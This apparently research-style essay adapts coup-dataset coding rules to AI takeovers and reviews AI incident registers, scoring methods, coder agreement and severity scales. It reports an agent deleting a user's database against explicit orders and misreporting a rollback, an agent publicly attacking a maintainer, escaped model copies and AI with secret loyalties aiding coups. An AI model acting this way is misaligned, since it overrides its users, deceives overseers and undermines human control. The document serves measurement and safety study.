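The totals also change when no new coups have happened. An earlier version of the Cline data, which ran to 2023, had 1,000 events. According to the Cline Center's version history, researchers have since added 161, including 66 from Powell and Thyne's discarded events and 47 from Colpus. Between the two versions, the number of realised coups grew by about 7%, attempted coups by 16% and conspiracies by 37%. The counts change most for the kinds of event with the least evidence, so a future register of AI takeovers should report discovered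 plans, attempts and successes separately.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Coups have always required cooperation. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

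The analysis identifies three dangers. An AI workforce could have a *singular loyalty*, openly obeying one person or a small group. For example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which should prevail when they conflict. AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. If they helped build the next generation of systems, they could pass the loyalty on. The third danger is *exclusive access*, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

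These dangers could lead to a coup in several ways. Someone might command, secretly control or hack the robots of an automated army, or use AI to build a private force before anybody noticed. Controlling only part of the army might be enough. Davidson and colleagues point out that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and small groups like this have succeeded when other forces did not intervene. AI could also help with older methods, including an *executive coup*, in which a head of state removes one check on their power after another from within the political system.

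Davidson and colleagues reason from scenarios and historical comparisons, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, far beyond the systems available when they wrote in April 2025. Past cases give some support to their central point about refusal. *Trump Self-Coup Attempt* compares attempts by sitting leaders to seize more power and finds that the successful ones had the military's backing. A leader whose forces could not refuse orders would already have that backing.

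However, developers can choose whether AI systems obey every order. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to take over. A robot that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than an officer who is afraid to disobey. But Davidson and colleagues also warn that armies may be reluctant to let machines judge whether an order is legal.

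### Where the coup rules break down for AI

The rule on *perpetrators* fails first, because an AI system is not an official. If a model seized control by itself, Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude it for the same reason they exclude rebels and invaders. Even the Cline Center's broader rules require a person to have started the coup. When a person directs the AI, whether the seizure counts as a coup depends on where that person works. In one Forethought scenario, the head of a government AI project secretly makes the army's drones loyal to himself and surrounds the White House. This would be a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules, but not if he headed a private company instead.

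The coding rule for foreign support suggests a partial solution. It depends on who the main actor was, so Iran in 1953 counts as a coup because the CIA played a supporting role. Similarly, coders could treat AI as a tool when a person chose the target and gave the orders, and use a separate category when no one did. Secret loyalties would still make cases hard to classify, because the officer who deploys the system may not know whom it serves. Coders would have to find out who gave the system that loyalty.

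*Illegality* is a poor test because people can hand over power lawfully. A legislature could vote to let software set the national budget. Davidson and colleagues mention, but don't pursue, the possibility of a company "outgrowing the state". With a monopoly on advanced AI, it could buy most of a country's resources and become the government in practice without breaking a law or using force. A coup dataset would not record this. For a model acting alone, "illegal" is also hard to interpret because laws are addressed to people. "Unauthorised" works better, since coders could check whether the model exceeded the permissions given by someone entitled to grant them.

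*Overtness* creates a different problem. Powell and Thyne use visible action because it is easy to verify, but a secret loyalty might sit inside an army's systems for years. Their rules would date the coup to the day the robots moved, long after the army could no longer resist. Coders could instead record the dates on which the loyalty was installed and discovered. If auditors found it before anyone used it, the case would fit the Cline Center's "conspiracy" category.

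The evidence for such hidden plans could be better than for human ones, because software can be examined. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. An outside coder would therefore need to know what kind of access auditors had before treating a failed search as evidence that there is no hidden plan.

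A government might still falsely claim to have stopped an AI takeover in order to justify emergency powers. In *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, coders flag an attempt by humans as possibly staged if the only evidence comes from the leader and opponents accuse the leader of having arranged it. The same flag could apply when a company or ministry is the only source for its own story.

There may also be no single *executive* to unseat. An AI system could take control of a port, a bank or the company that built it while the president remained in office, or a prime minister might read out decisions made by software. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* deals with figureheads by recording who really led the regime and excluding attempts against leaders who held power in name only. But that works only if somebody can identify the real leader, which may be hard if the prime minister's software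 draws on several models from different suppliers.

The rule that a coup needs no minimum level of violence also works for a seizure of control by AI, because a system could lock every official out of the government's computers without hurting anyone.

The *seven-day* rule applies less well to AI. A week is a short time for a government, but it might be a long time for an AI system. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a system thinking ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do 30 days' worth of human thinking in one day. At that rate, it would do about seven months' worth in a week. Measuring duration is still useful, because a coder can record how long people were unable to stop a system without having to determine the system's goals.

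### Coding the two cases

Neither the escaped-copy case nor the loyal-AI case would enter Powell and Thyne's dataset.

| Test | Escaped copy | Loyal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chief executive the target? | No, the developer loses control | No, the chief executive gains power |
| Does the perpetrator belong to the state? | No, unless an official directed the model | Yes |
| Is it illegal? | Probably, if the model entered the servers without permission | Yes, once the AI carries out an unlawful order |
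| Is it overt? | Only if the model makes a visible bid for power | Not if the orders are secret |
| Does it last seven days? | Yes, ten days | Yes, if the arrangement survives |
| Result | Not a coup | Not a coup |

This result is sensible for the escaped copy, which has avoided its developer but has not taken over a government. If coders changed the target from "the chief executive" to "whoever is entitled to shut the model down", the case would count as a successful seizure under the seven-day rule and a failed one under Marshall and Marshall's one-month rule.

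The loyal-AI case is more serious, but the rules exclude it because the person seizing power already holds the top job, which is a bad reason to leave it out. Political scientists call such a seizure a *self-coup*, an auto-coup or, in Spanish, an *autogolpe*. In 1962, for example, Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria through a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne discarded 52 events of this kind because nobody tried to unseat the leader.

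Excluding self-coups does little harm for their purposes, because they wanted to study how leaders fall, and they direct readers interested in self-coups to another dataset. A register of AI-enabled seizures that copied this rule would omit one of the most important kinds of case. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Heads of state are also well placed to demand that government systems obey them.

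Self-coups also seem to succeed more often than ordinary coups. Zhu counts 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, of which 87 (79%) succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. But Zhu includes only leaders who tried to stay in office when they should have handed over power, and leaves out those who expanded their powers during a lawful term. The loyal-AI case would therefore be missing from this dataset too, at least until the head of government's term ran out.

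The Cline Center's definition comes closest, since it covers a chief executive who uses illegal or extra-legal means to take on extraordinary powers or to make other parts of the government powerless. If the AI systems helped the leader ignore the courts, the case would clearly qualify. If they merely replaced some mid-level officials who used to say no, coders could reasonably disagree. Marshall and Marshall record self-coups separately from coups, but only when the leader subverts the constitution and imposes an autocratic regime, so a warning based on their records would come late.

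### A rule that covers both cases

A rule for AI could start from a power that someone is entitled to use, such as the power to shut down a model or to refuse an unlawful order. Coders would record a seizure when a person or an AI system, without authority, made that power ineffective for at least seven days. They would separately record who lost the power, who gained it (possibly nobody), whether a person directed the AI, and whether the seizure succeeded, failed or was still only a plan.

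Under this rule, the escaped-copy case counts as a seizure of control from the developer, and the loyal-AI case counts as a seizure from the officials. The database case does not count, because the user could still stop the agent even though it had disobeyed him. The benefits-office case does not count either, because the ministry chose to use the software and any loss of control there is gradual.

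The rule is also broad enough to cover an employee who used an AI agent to lock a small firm out of its accounts for eight days. The Cline Center excludes such minor cases by requiring the target to have meaningful control over national policy, but that condition would also exclude the escaped copy. A register meant for early warning should probably include small cases and grade them by severity, while one meant to count government takeovers should keep the Center's condition.

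The loyal-AI case is harder to date. The officials lose their power when their refusal stops making a difference, which could be the day the AI systems become able to replace them. Nothing visible has to happen that day. The first sign might be an unlawful order that the systems carry out after an official has refused it, and a patient leader could wait years before giving such an order.

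## Recording AI incidents and checking that coders agree

A register limited to seizures of control that last a week would have few entries, if any. Researchers who want earlier warnings collect smaller events, such as an agent deleting files after its user told it not to. These happen far more often, but newspapers report few of them, and people can reasonably disagree about what they show.

The *AI Incident Database*, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, draws heavily on the news. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The *Loss of Control Observatory* searches social media instead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%*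 (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's figures. The two projects use different sources and rules, so the gap between their totals is weak evidence of how AI systems behaved that summer.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, a paper on the Observatory's prototype, CLTR researchers Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) look for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify. Despite the Observatory's name, hardly any of these cases would be a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition.

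They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI along with a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared chat. They wanted transcripts because these show what a system wrote, whereas most news stories report only what somebody said about it. News coverage also favours dramatic harm and can take weeks to reach a database.

| Step, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number left |
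|---|---|
| Posts that match the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model flags as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The *inclusion rule* requires a post to reach a score of 5. To do so, the post must have a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an ordinary error must be a less plausible explanation. The instructions tell the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to give lower scores to jokes, advertising and cases where the user provoked the behaviour.

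The total depends heavily on this rule, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. If the researchers had required a score of at least 6, they would have reported 182 incidents. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

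The scale also combines the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour into one score, so a 5 can mean a poorly documented serious act or a well-documented trivial one. Scoring them separately would remove this ambiguity.

*De-duplication* matters because one event can produce many posts. An agent's mass deletion of one user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. This sometimes combined unrelated incidents, such as six cases in which Claude had deleted data. A further review of the larger groups separated these. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

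Verification is the weakest step. Links to shared chats are very hard to fake, but screenshots are easy to fake, and the researchers rely mainly on the scoring model to reject implausible ones. They investigated only some cases further. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines and no single report is certain. The comparison is fair for spotting a new kind of behaviour but less reassuring for monthly totals, because an undetected fake adds as much to the count as a real case. Compilers of coup datasets had the same problem with events that turned out never to have happened.

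The last step is to assign a *severity score*, which depends largely on the response the harm required. Harm is "low" if routine correction was enough, "medium" if it took unusual effort or expertise, and "high" if it was severe or needed outside help. The instructions define seven levels, from "none" to "catastrophic", but the model's answer form offers only five, omitting "very low" and "catastrophic". No catastrophic incident has needed coding yet, but a trial run with invented extreme cases would have revealed the omission.

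Most of the harms so far were minor or easy to reverse. In one of the worse cases, an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence could explain this case, and most of the other serious ones, just as well as scheming.

### Traces other than transcripts

People post about AI systems that annoy or frighten them. Officials at the benefits office would have no reason to post a transcript, since they have seen nothing strange. Company programmers may see plenty of strange behaviour but be unable to share it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what outsiders could observe besides such posts. They interviewed 14 experts in fields including AI security and *open-source intelligence* (drawing conclusions from publicly available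 information). From these interviews and a literature review, they compiled 12 observable traces and rated each for feasibility and value.

User transcripts rate high for both ease of access and value. Procurement records and budgets are also easy to get and could show an institution gradually becoming dependent on a system, but they have only medium value. Non-stop activity at an inhuman pace ranks lowest for value because it is easy to mimic.

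Unexpected copying between servers is the most important trace of an escaped copy, but it is hard to monitor unless a regulator can demand access to private data. Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of them at every step. They suggest that outsiders could do this without privileged access, which seems optimistic because they also note that the companies are the ones who can see the traffic. A copy running entirely on its own hardware would not produce this traffic.

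Bollinger and colleagues write that no real loss of control has been confirmed, so nobody has tested these traces on one. They also credit the Observatory with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents. Both statements can be true only because they rely on different definitions, and quoting either one in a headline without its definition will mislead people.

### Why a count can rise

The Observatory's monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in its first month of data to 319 in its fifth. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply discussing the subject more. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more discussion doesn't explain the increase. But neither comparison measures how many people were using agents, and companies released several popular agent products during those months. The researchers acknowledge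 that agent use may have grown and that users may have become better at posting convincing evidence.

IT之家 reports that incidents nearly doubled from 158 in June to 306 in July, and that the daily average reached a record 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August. That is only about 8% above the previous record of 10.5, set in March. The count had fallen by roughly half before June, so most of the increase returned it to its earlier level. The report's headline assigns all 1,664 incidents to 2026, but its text gives that number as a running total up to 9 August. Since the Observatory's data start in October 2025, the total probably includes some cases from that year.

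Counts also rise when people look harder for incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a security test in summer 2026 in which OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly found similar incidents that had already happened at other firms but that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Far more may remain undisclosed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of internal episodes.

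A wider definition or a new source also raises the count. If the Observatory started to search Reddit, its total would jump immediately. Replacing the scoring model could also change the scores of thousands of posts from 4 to 5 or from 5 to 4. The remedy is to run the new version on the old posts as well and publish both series.

An invented example shows how much these changes can matter. Suppose a register records three times as many incidents in July as in January.

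| Invented figures | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Incidents that meet January's inclusion rule | 100 | 240 |
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 60 million |
| Recorded incidents per million sessions, same rule | 10 | 4 |
| Share of all incidents that users report | 1% | 2% |
| Estimated incidents per million sessions | 1,000 | 200 |

The headline count triples, but the estimated rate of incidents per session falls by 80%. Agents have become much safer by this measure, which is the one an engineer needs when comparing two models. The estimated total still rises from 10,000 to 12,000 incidents, which makes more work for the people who deal with them, so an emergency planner needs that figure.

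The opposite error is also possible, because the count could stay flat while the rate climbed if users grew so used to disobedient agents that they stopped posting about them. Sessions are also an imperfect denominator, since an agent that works alone for eight hours has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a single question.

For real incidents, only the developers have most of these numbers, so outsiders have to use substitutes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It notes that incidents have had more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share corrects for the growing coverage of AI, but not for its growing use.

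The unit of counting matters when datasets are combined. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) counts as one incident in the same monitor, but it covers a news story about the Observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents. A researcher who merged the two datasets would count some events twice.

### A codebook entry

The table below is a draft codebook, or set of coding rules, for a register of small incidents. Its last column applies the rules to the database case, in which a coding agent on Replit's platform deleted Jason Lemkin's data.

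| Field | Instruction to coders | Database case |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One system's connected series of actions in one organisation. Add later reports to the same entry. | One entry |
| Date | The day the system acted, not the day someone reported it. | July 2025 |
| Setting | Real use or test. Exclude tests. | Real use |
| Forbidden action | "Yes" if someone entitled to direct the system gave an explicit instruction and the system then acted against it. "No" if the records show otherwise. "Unclear" if they are incomplete. | Yes. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. |
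| False report | "Yes" if the system made a false statement about its work. Do not judge whether it meant to deceive. | Yes. It wrongly said that a rollback would not work. |
| Ability to stop | "Yes" if someone entitled to stop the system did so or could have. | Yes |
| Evidence | A: logs, or confirmation by the operator. B: transcript or screenshot. C: one person's account. | A, if the chief executive's public response counts as confirmation |

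An incident enters the register if it happened in real use and the answer on forbidden action is "yes". The database case therefore qualifies, although it would not count as a seizure of control. Replit's chief executive announced new safeguards, and coders could disagree about whether that confirms every detail of Lemkin's account, so the evidence field needs another line.

The first two fields would prevent a mistake that the Observatory's data seem to contain, which is counting one event twice under two wrong dates. The Observatory's software grouped five posts about Replit, but the reviewers split them into five incidents, partly because the posts were spread over 93 days. One post, from 21 October 2025, describes the deletion of a production database during a code freeze. Another, from 21 December, is described as a later report of the production database deletion. Both appear to be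 about Lemkin's database, which the agent deleted in July, three months before the study period began. The reviewers kept together 11 posts about a different deletion that were spread over 90 days, so they didn't apply the time limit evenly.

### Measuring agreement

If two people apply the codebook separately and get different answers, the data depend on who did the coding. Suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and decide whether each involved a forbidden action.

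| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often, especially if both said "no" most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

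Each coder says "yes" 30% of the time. By chance, both would say "yes" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of incidents and "no" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are rules of thumb, and with a sample of only 100, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.71.

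A kappa of 0.52 is good enough for a rough total, since both coders found 30 cases, but not for a list of named cases. When one coder says "yes", the other agrees only two-thirds of the time, so a company on the list could fairly object that another coder would have left it off. For the same reason, a legal duty to report incidents should not depend on a variable that coders disagree about this often.

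Even the rough total is reliable only because the coders' disagreements happened to cancel out. If the first coder had said "yes" and the second "no" on all 20 disputed incidents, the first would have counted 40 cases and the second only 20, yet kappa would have risen slightly, to about 0.55. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table as well as the kappa.

Rare events cause a different problem. If both coders said "yes" on 2 incidents and "no" on 88, and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying "yes" to five of them, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.23. The raw agreement is high almost entirely because of easy cases that both coders marked "no". Serious losses of control are rare, so registers of them will often have this problem.

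### How well real coders do

Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two experts score 52 posts on the scale from 0 to 9. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises a four-point gap much more than a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. The researchers describe the model's result as exceeding human agreement.

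That comparison favors the model because a consensus smooths out individual experts' errors, making it easier to agree with than a single expert. The 52 posts also included clear examples of scheming and posts with none, whereas the Observatory's total depends on telling a score of 4 from a 5. A test on 200 borderline posts would be more informative.

Coders of the AI Incident Database have found severity much harder to code. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses an AI model to code the database's reports in two steps. The model first summarises the incident and identifies the harms. It then rates their severity in 10 categories, such as physical harm and financial loss, without access to the original reports, because commentary in them had led to errors. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by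 one or two points.

But a human's rating may not be a reliable standard either. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently coded 10 incidents from the database. Their weighted kappa was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm. Several AI models matched or beat the human figure on severity, but this shows only that they are about as reliable as people at a task that people do inconsistently. The low kappa for severity may partly reflect the rarity problem, since most incidents probably cause no harm in most of the 10 categories.

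On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions, after which it matched the human reviewers. But it based its proposals on errors the models had made on the same 10 incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The researchers plan to set aside other incidents for later checks.

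High consistency does not show that incidents were coded correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when MIT's researchers repeated a question, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Two people can also agree perfectly on how to code a report that relies on a forged screenshot.

### When coders can't agree

When a variable is unreliable, the first step is to read the disputed cases. Often the coders understood the incident the same way but read the instruction differently, and a clearer sentence or a worked example fixes the problem. The coders then need to test the revised instruction on cases neither has seen.

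Some questions, such as "Did the agent lie?", require coders to judge intent, which nobody can observe. The draft codebook instead has coders record whether the agent said something false about its work, which they can check against the logs. Evidence that the agent knew the statement was false, such as an earlier message with the correct figure, can go in a separate field.

A scale can have too many levels for coders to apply consistently. Coders who can't tell "low" harm from "medium" may still agree on whether the victim needed outside help, so merging levels can turn an unreliable seven-point scale into a reliable three-point one. However, the merged scale no longer records gradual worsening within a level.

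If coders still disagree, a register can publish the extent of their disagreement. In the 100-incident example, both coders said "yes" to 20 cases and at least one did to 40, so reporting "between 20 and 40" is more honest than reporting 30. The Observatory could also report 698 incidents at a score of 5 and 182 at a score of 6. If coders still can't agree well enough on a variable, it can stay in the written description of each case, where it may help an investigator, but it shouldn't appear in a trend line or trigger an alarm.

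## Grading how severe and how lasting a loss is

Expert coders disagree about severity partly because the word covers how many people an event harms, how badly, and for how long. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to separate these by using *severity* for how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* for how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm means both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting any process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Persistence doesn't include the work of recovery, which would be like standing the fallen dominoes up again.

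Their taxonomy has three degrees.

| Degree | Severity | Persistence | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Fairly easy to contain | Losses below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible, such as human extinction | Permanent | Existential catastrophe |

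The paper includes Deviation in its taxonomy but does not count it as a loss of control. It puts the database case in this category, along with an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The rest of the paper, which recommends limits on where AI systems work and what they may do, covers only the two higher degrees.

### Putting a price on twelve scenarios

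Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these had an outcome specific enough to price, either from a published estimate or with a rough calculation.

They converted each price into a score:

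score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The bottom of the scale is a loss of $1, and the top is $550 trillion, roughly the dollar value assigned to human extinction. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in loss adds about 6.8 points. A score of 50 therefore corresponds to a loss of about $23 million, far less than half the value assigned to extinction.

The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The logarithm of $1.4 billion is 9.146 and that of $550 trillion is 14.740, so the boundary scores 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62. A loss of $30 billion scores 100 × 10.477 / 14.740, or about 71. The paper gives $30 billion as the cost of the cheapest scenario on its graph, but its list of estimates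 includes two cheaper ones.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself to other computers and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause three months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
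| An AI-assisted pandemic does as much damage as Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| A pandemic kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Some of these estimates are very rough. In another scenario, a security AI locks administrators out of hospitals and ports across the US. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost by imagining a hurricane hitting the whole country, which gave a lower bound of $1.28 trillion based on Hurricane Sandy and an upper bound of $25.4 trillion based on Hurricane Maria. On the logarithmic scale, that twentyfold range covers only nine points, from 82 to 91, and the scenario is Bounded throughout. The scale therefore sorts events into broad categories quite reliably even when the cost is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

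The paper does not estimate the cost of the database case. If Jason Lemkin's repair work and lost business came to $10,000, the case would score 27. At $100,000 it would score 34, and at $1 million, 41. The exact cost hardly matters, because the deletion would have had to cost $1.4 billion to reach the boundary.

The choice of boundary matters more. Stix and colleagues adopted the highest threshold they found, but the same US assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power station, it would meet the government's threshold for a national-level event, but Stix and colleagues would still class it as a Deviation.

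### One number on two axes

The scenarios rarely included enough detail about persistence for Stix and colleagues to put a dollar figure on it, so they used the same figure for both severity and persistence. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the graph shows only one measurement.

This hides how hard a system is to stop, as two invented cases show. Suppose an automated trading system destroys $500 billion of wealth in 20 minutes before somebody switches it off. It scores 79 for severity, which seems fair, but also 79 for persistence, although it was easy to stop. Now suppose a scheduling program wastes $50,000 a year at a hospital that is unable to remove it for 30 years. Its persistence score is only 42, because the total loss is $1.5 million.

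The least costly scenario in the table has the same problem. Its AI system runs illicit copies of itself, bribes people to approve its work, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. The scenario counts as Bounded only because the system steals billions of dollars. If the system had stolen $1 billion, the scenario would score 61 and count as a Deviation, a category meant for events that are easy to contain.

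Stix and colleagues defend using cost to measure persistence by citing evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage. They accept that severity and persistence can differ but consider them "quasi-equivalent" for these 12 scenarios. That is true of extinction, which is as severe and as permanent as an event can be. It's much less convincing for the email assistant scenario, in which people take years to notice the harm but the estimate covers only one year of extra medical bills. Counting 20 years of bills would raise the scenario's score from 66 to 75.

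### What a price leaves out

Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because it was too uncertain for their method. Even so, two of their four extinction scenarios come from passages about permanent disempowerment, and they priced both as though everyone had died. One of those passages calls extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, but a price would not capture the other forms, in which humanity survives.

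In a hypothetical case, AI systems run every government and large company, and household wealth doubles. People live comfortably, but no vote, strike or court case changes anything. There is no economic loss to enter into the formula, so the graph would not show even this severe loss of political control. Barrett and colleagues describe a view on which losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself, whatever happens next. Anyone who holds that view needs to measure how much control people have lost as well as the damage that followed.

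Requiring each scenario to have a dollar figure also affects the conclusion that small events aren't losses of control. Stix and colleagues reached that conclusion partly because none of the 12 scenarios fell below the $1.4 billion boundary. But people usually write AI scenarios to warn of disasters, and few would describe a deleted database in detail. The absence of small cases may therefore reflect what people choose to write about more than where loss of control begins.

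They acknowledge most of these limits. They call cost an imperfect proxy and suggest that later researchers might measure health or wellbeing instead. Either measure would better capture the case of the anxious email users, but neither would help with a population that was healthy and content but powerless. They also describe their boundaries as aids to intuition and warn that control may be lost before any damage appears. The taxonomy works best for telling a nuisance from a catastrophe and is much weaker as a measure of how firmly an AI system has escaped control.

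### Grading by the response

Ross Gruetzemacher's framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* starts from the Safety Report's distinction between costly and impossible recovery, and assigns no monetary values. Impossible recovery can mean extinction, but it can also include a future in which people live comfortably but have no influence.

Costly cases are either *adversarial*, if an AI system is deliberately undermining control, or *accidental*, if control fails because systems interact too quickly or people depend on them too much. An accident may end once somebody disconnects the systems involved, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. An adversarial system may adapt, so responders have to escalate and keep each measure in place until they are sure it has worked.

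The framework then grades incidents by the containment they merit:

- **Class 0** needs nothing more disruptive than shutting down a single data centre.
- **Class 1** justifies significant restrictions on critical infrastructure, such as cutting networks or closing whole cloud regions.
- **Class 2** justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, which could itself endanger billions of people.

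Gruetzemacher proposes ordering containment only if the incident's damage is roughly as great as the damage containment would cause. This is sensible advice for a minister but an unstable measure of severity, because it also depends on the cost of containment. Suppose an incident has done $10 billion of damage and is in Class 0 because closing a cloud region would cost the economy $50 billion. If the country then builds enough backup capacity to cut the cost of closure to $5 billion, an identical incident will be in Class 1.

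The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a safer approach by first defining a Category 1 cyberattack by its consequences, such as sustained disruption of essential services or loss of life, and then listing who should respond. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that the boundaries between his classes are unclear and that he has not explained how responders would tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one. On the first day of an emergency, responders may therefore have to guess how to classify it.

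### Lessons from nuclear and cyber scales

Nuclear regulators have worked on the same problem since 1990. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2009) describes a scale of seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7, Three Mile Island Level 5, and a single death from radiation Level 4.

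Raters separately assess harm to people and the environment, failures of barriers inside a facility, and failures of the safety measures meant to prevent an accident. The final rating is the highest of the three. For large accidents, they rate the quantity of radioactive material released rather than the dose people received, because a good evacuation can keep doses low even after a terrible accident. An AI scale should do the same, because if responders contain an escaped model quickly, the limited damage reflects their skill and is weak evidence of how serious the escape was.

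A near miss can also be rated, but it can reach Level 3, the highest level allowed, only if a complete failure of the safety measures could have caused a major accident. The IAEA manual allows a provisional rating based on what has happened so far, followed by a final one with an explanation of any change. It forbids raters to use the size of the emergency response as evidence, since authorities sometimes take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The nuclear scale excludes malicious acts, but an AI scale would have to include systems that work against their operators.

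Cyber agencies have more experience with deliberate attacks. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, measures how many organisations lost at least £1,000 in a cyber event and the event's total cost, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*. Its expert committee has 30 days to assess an event, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*.

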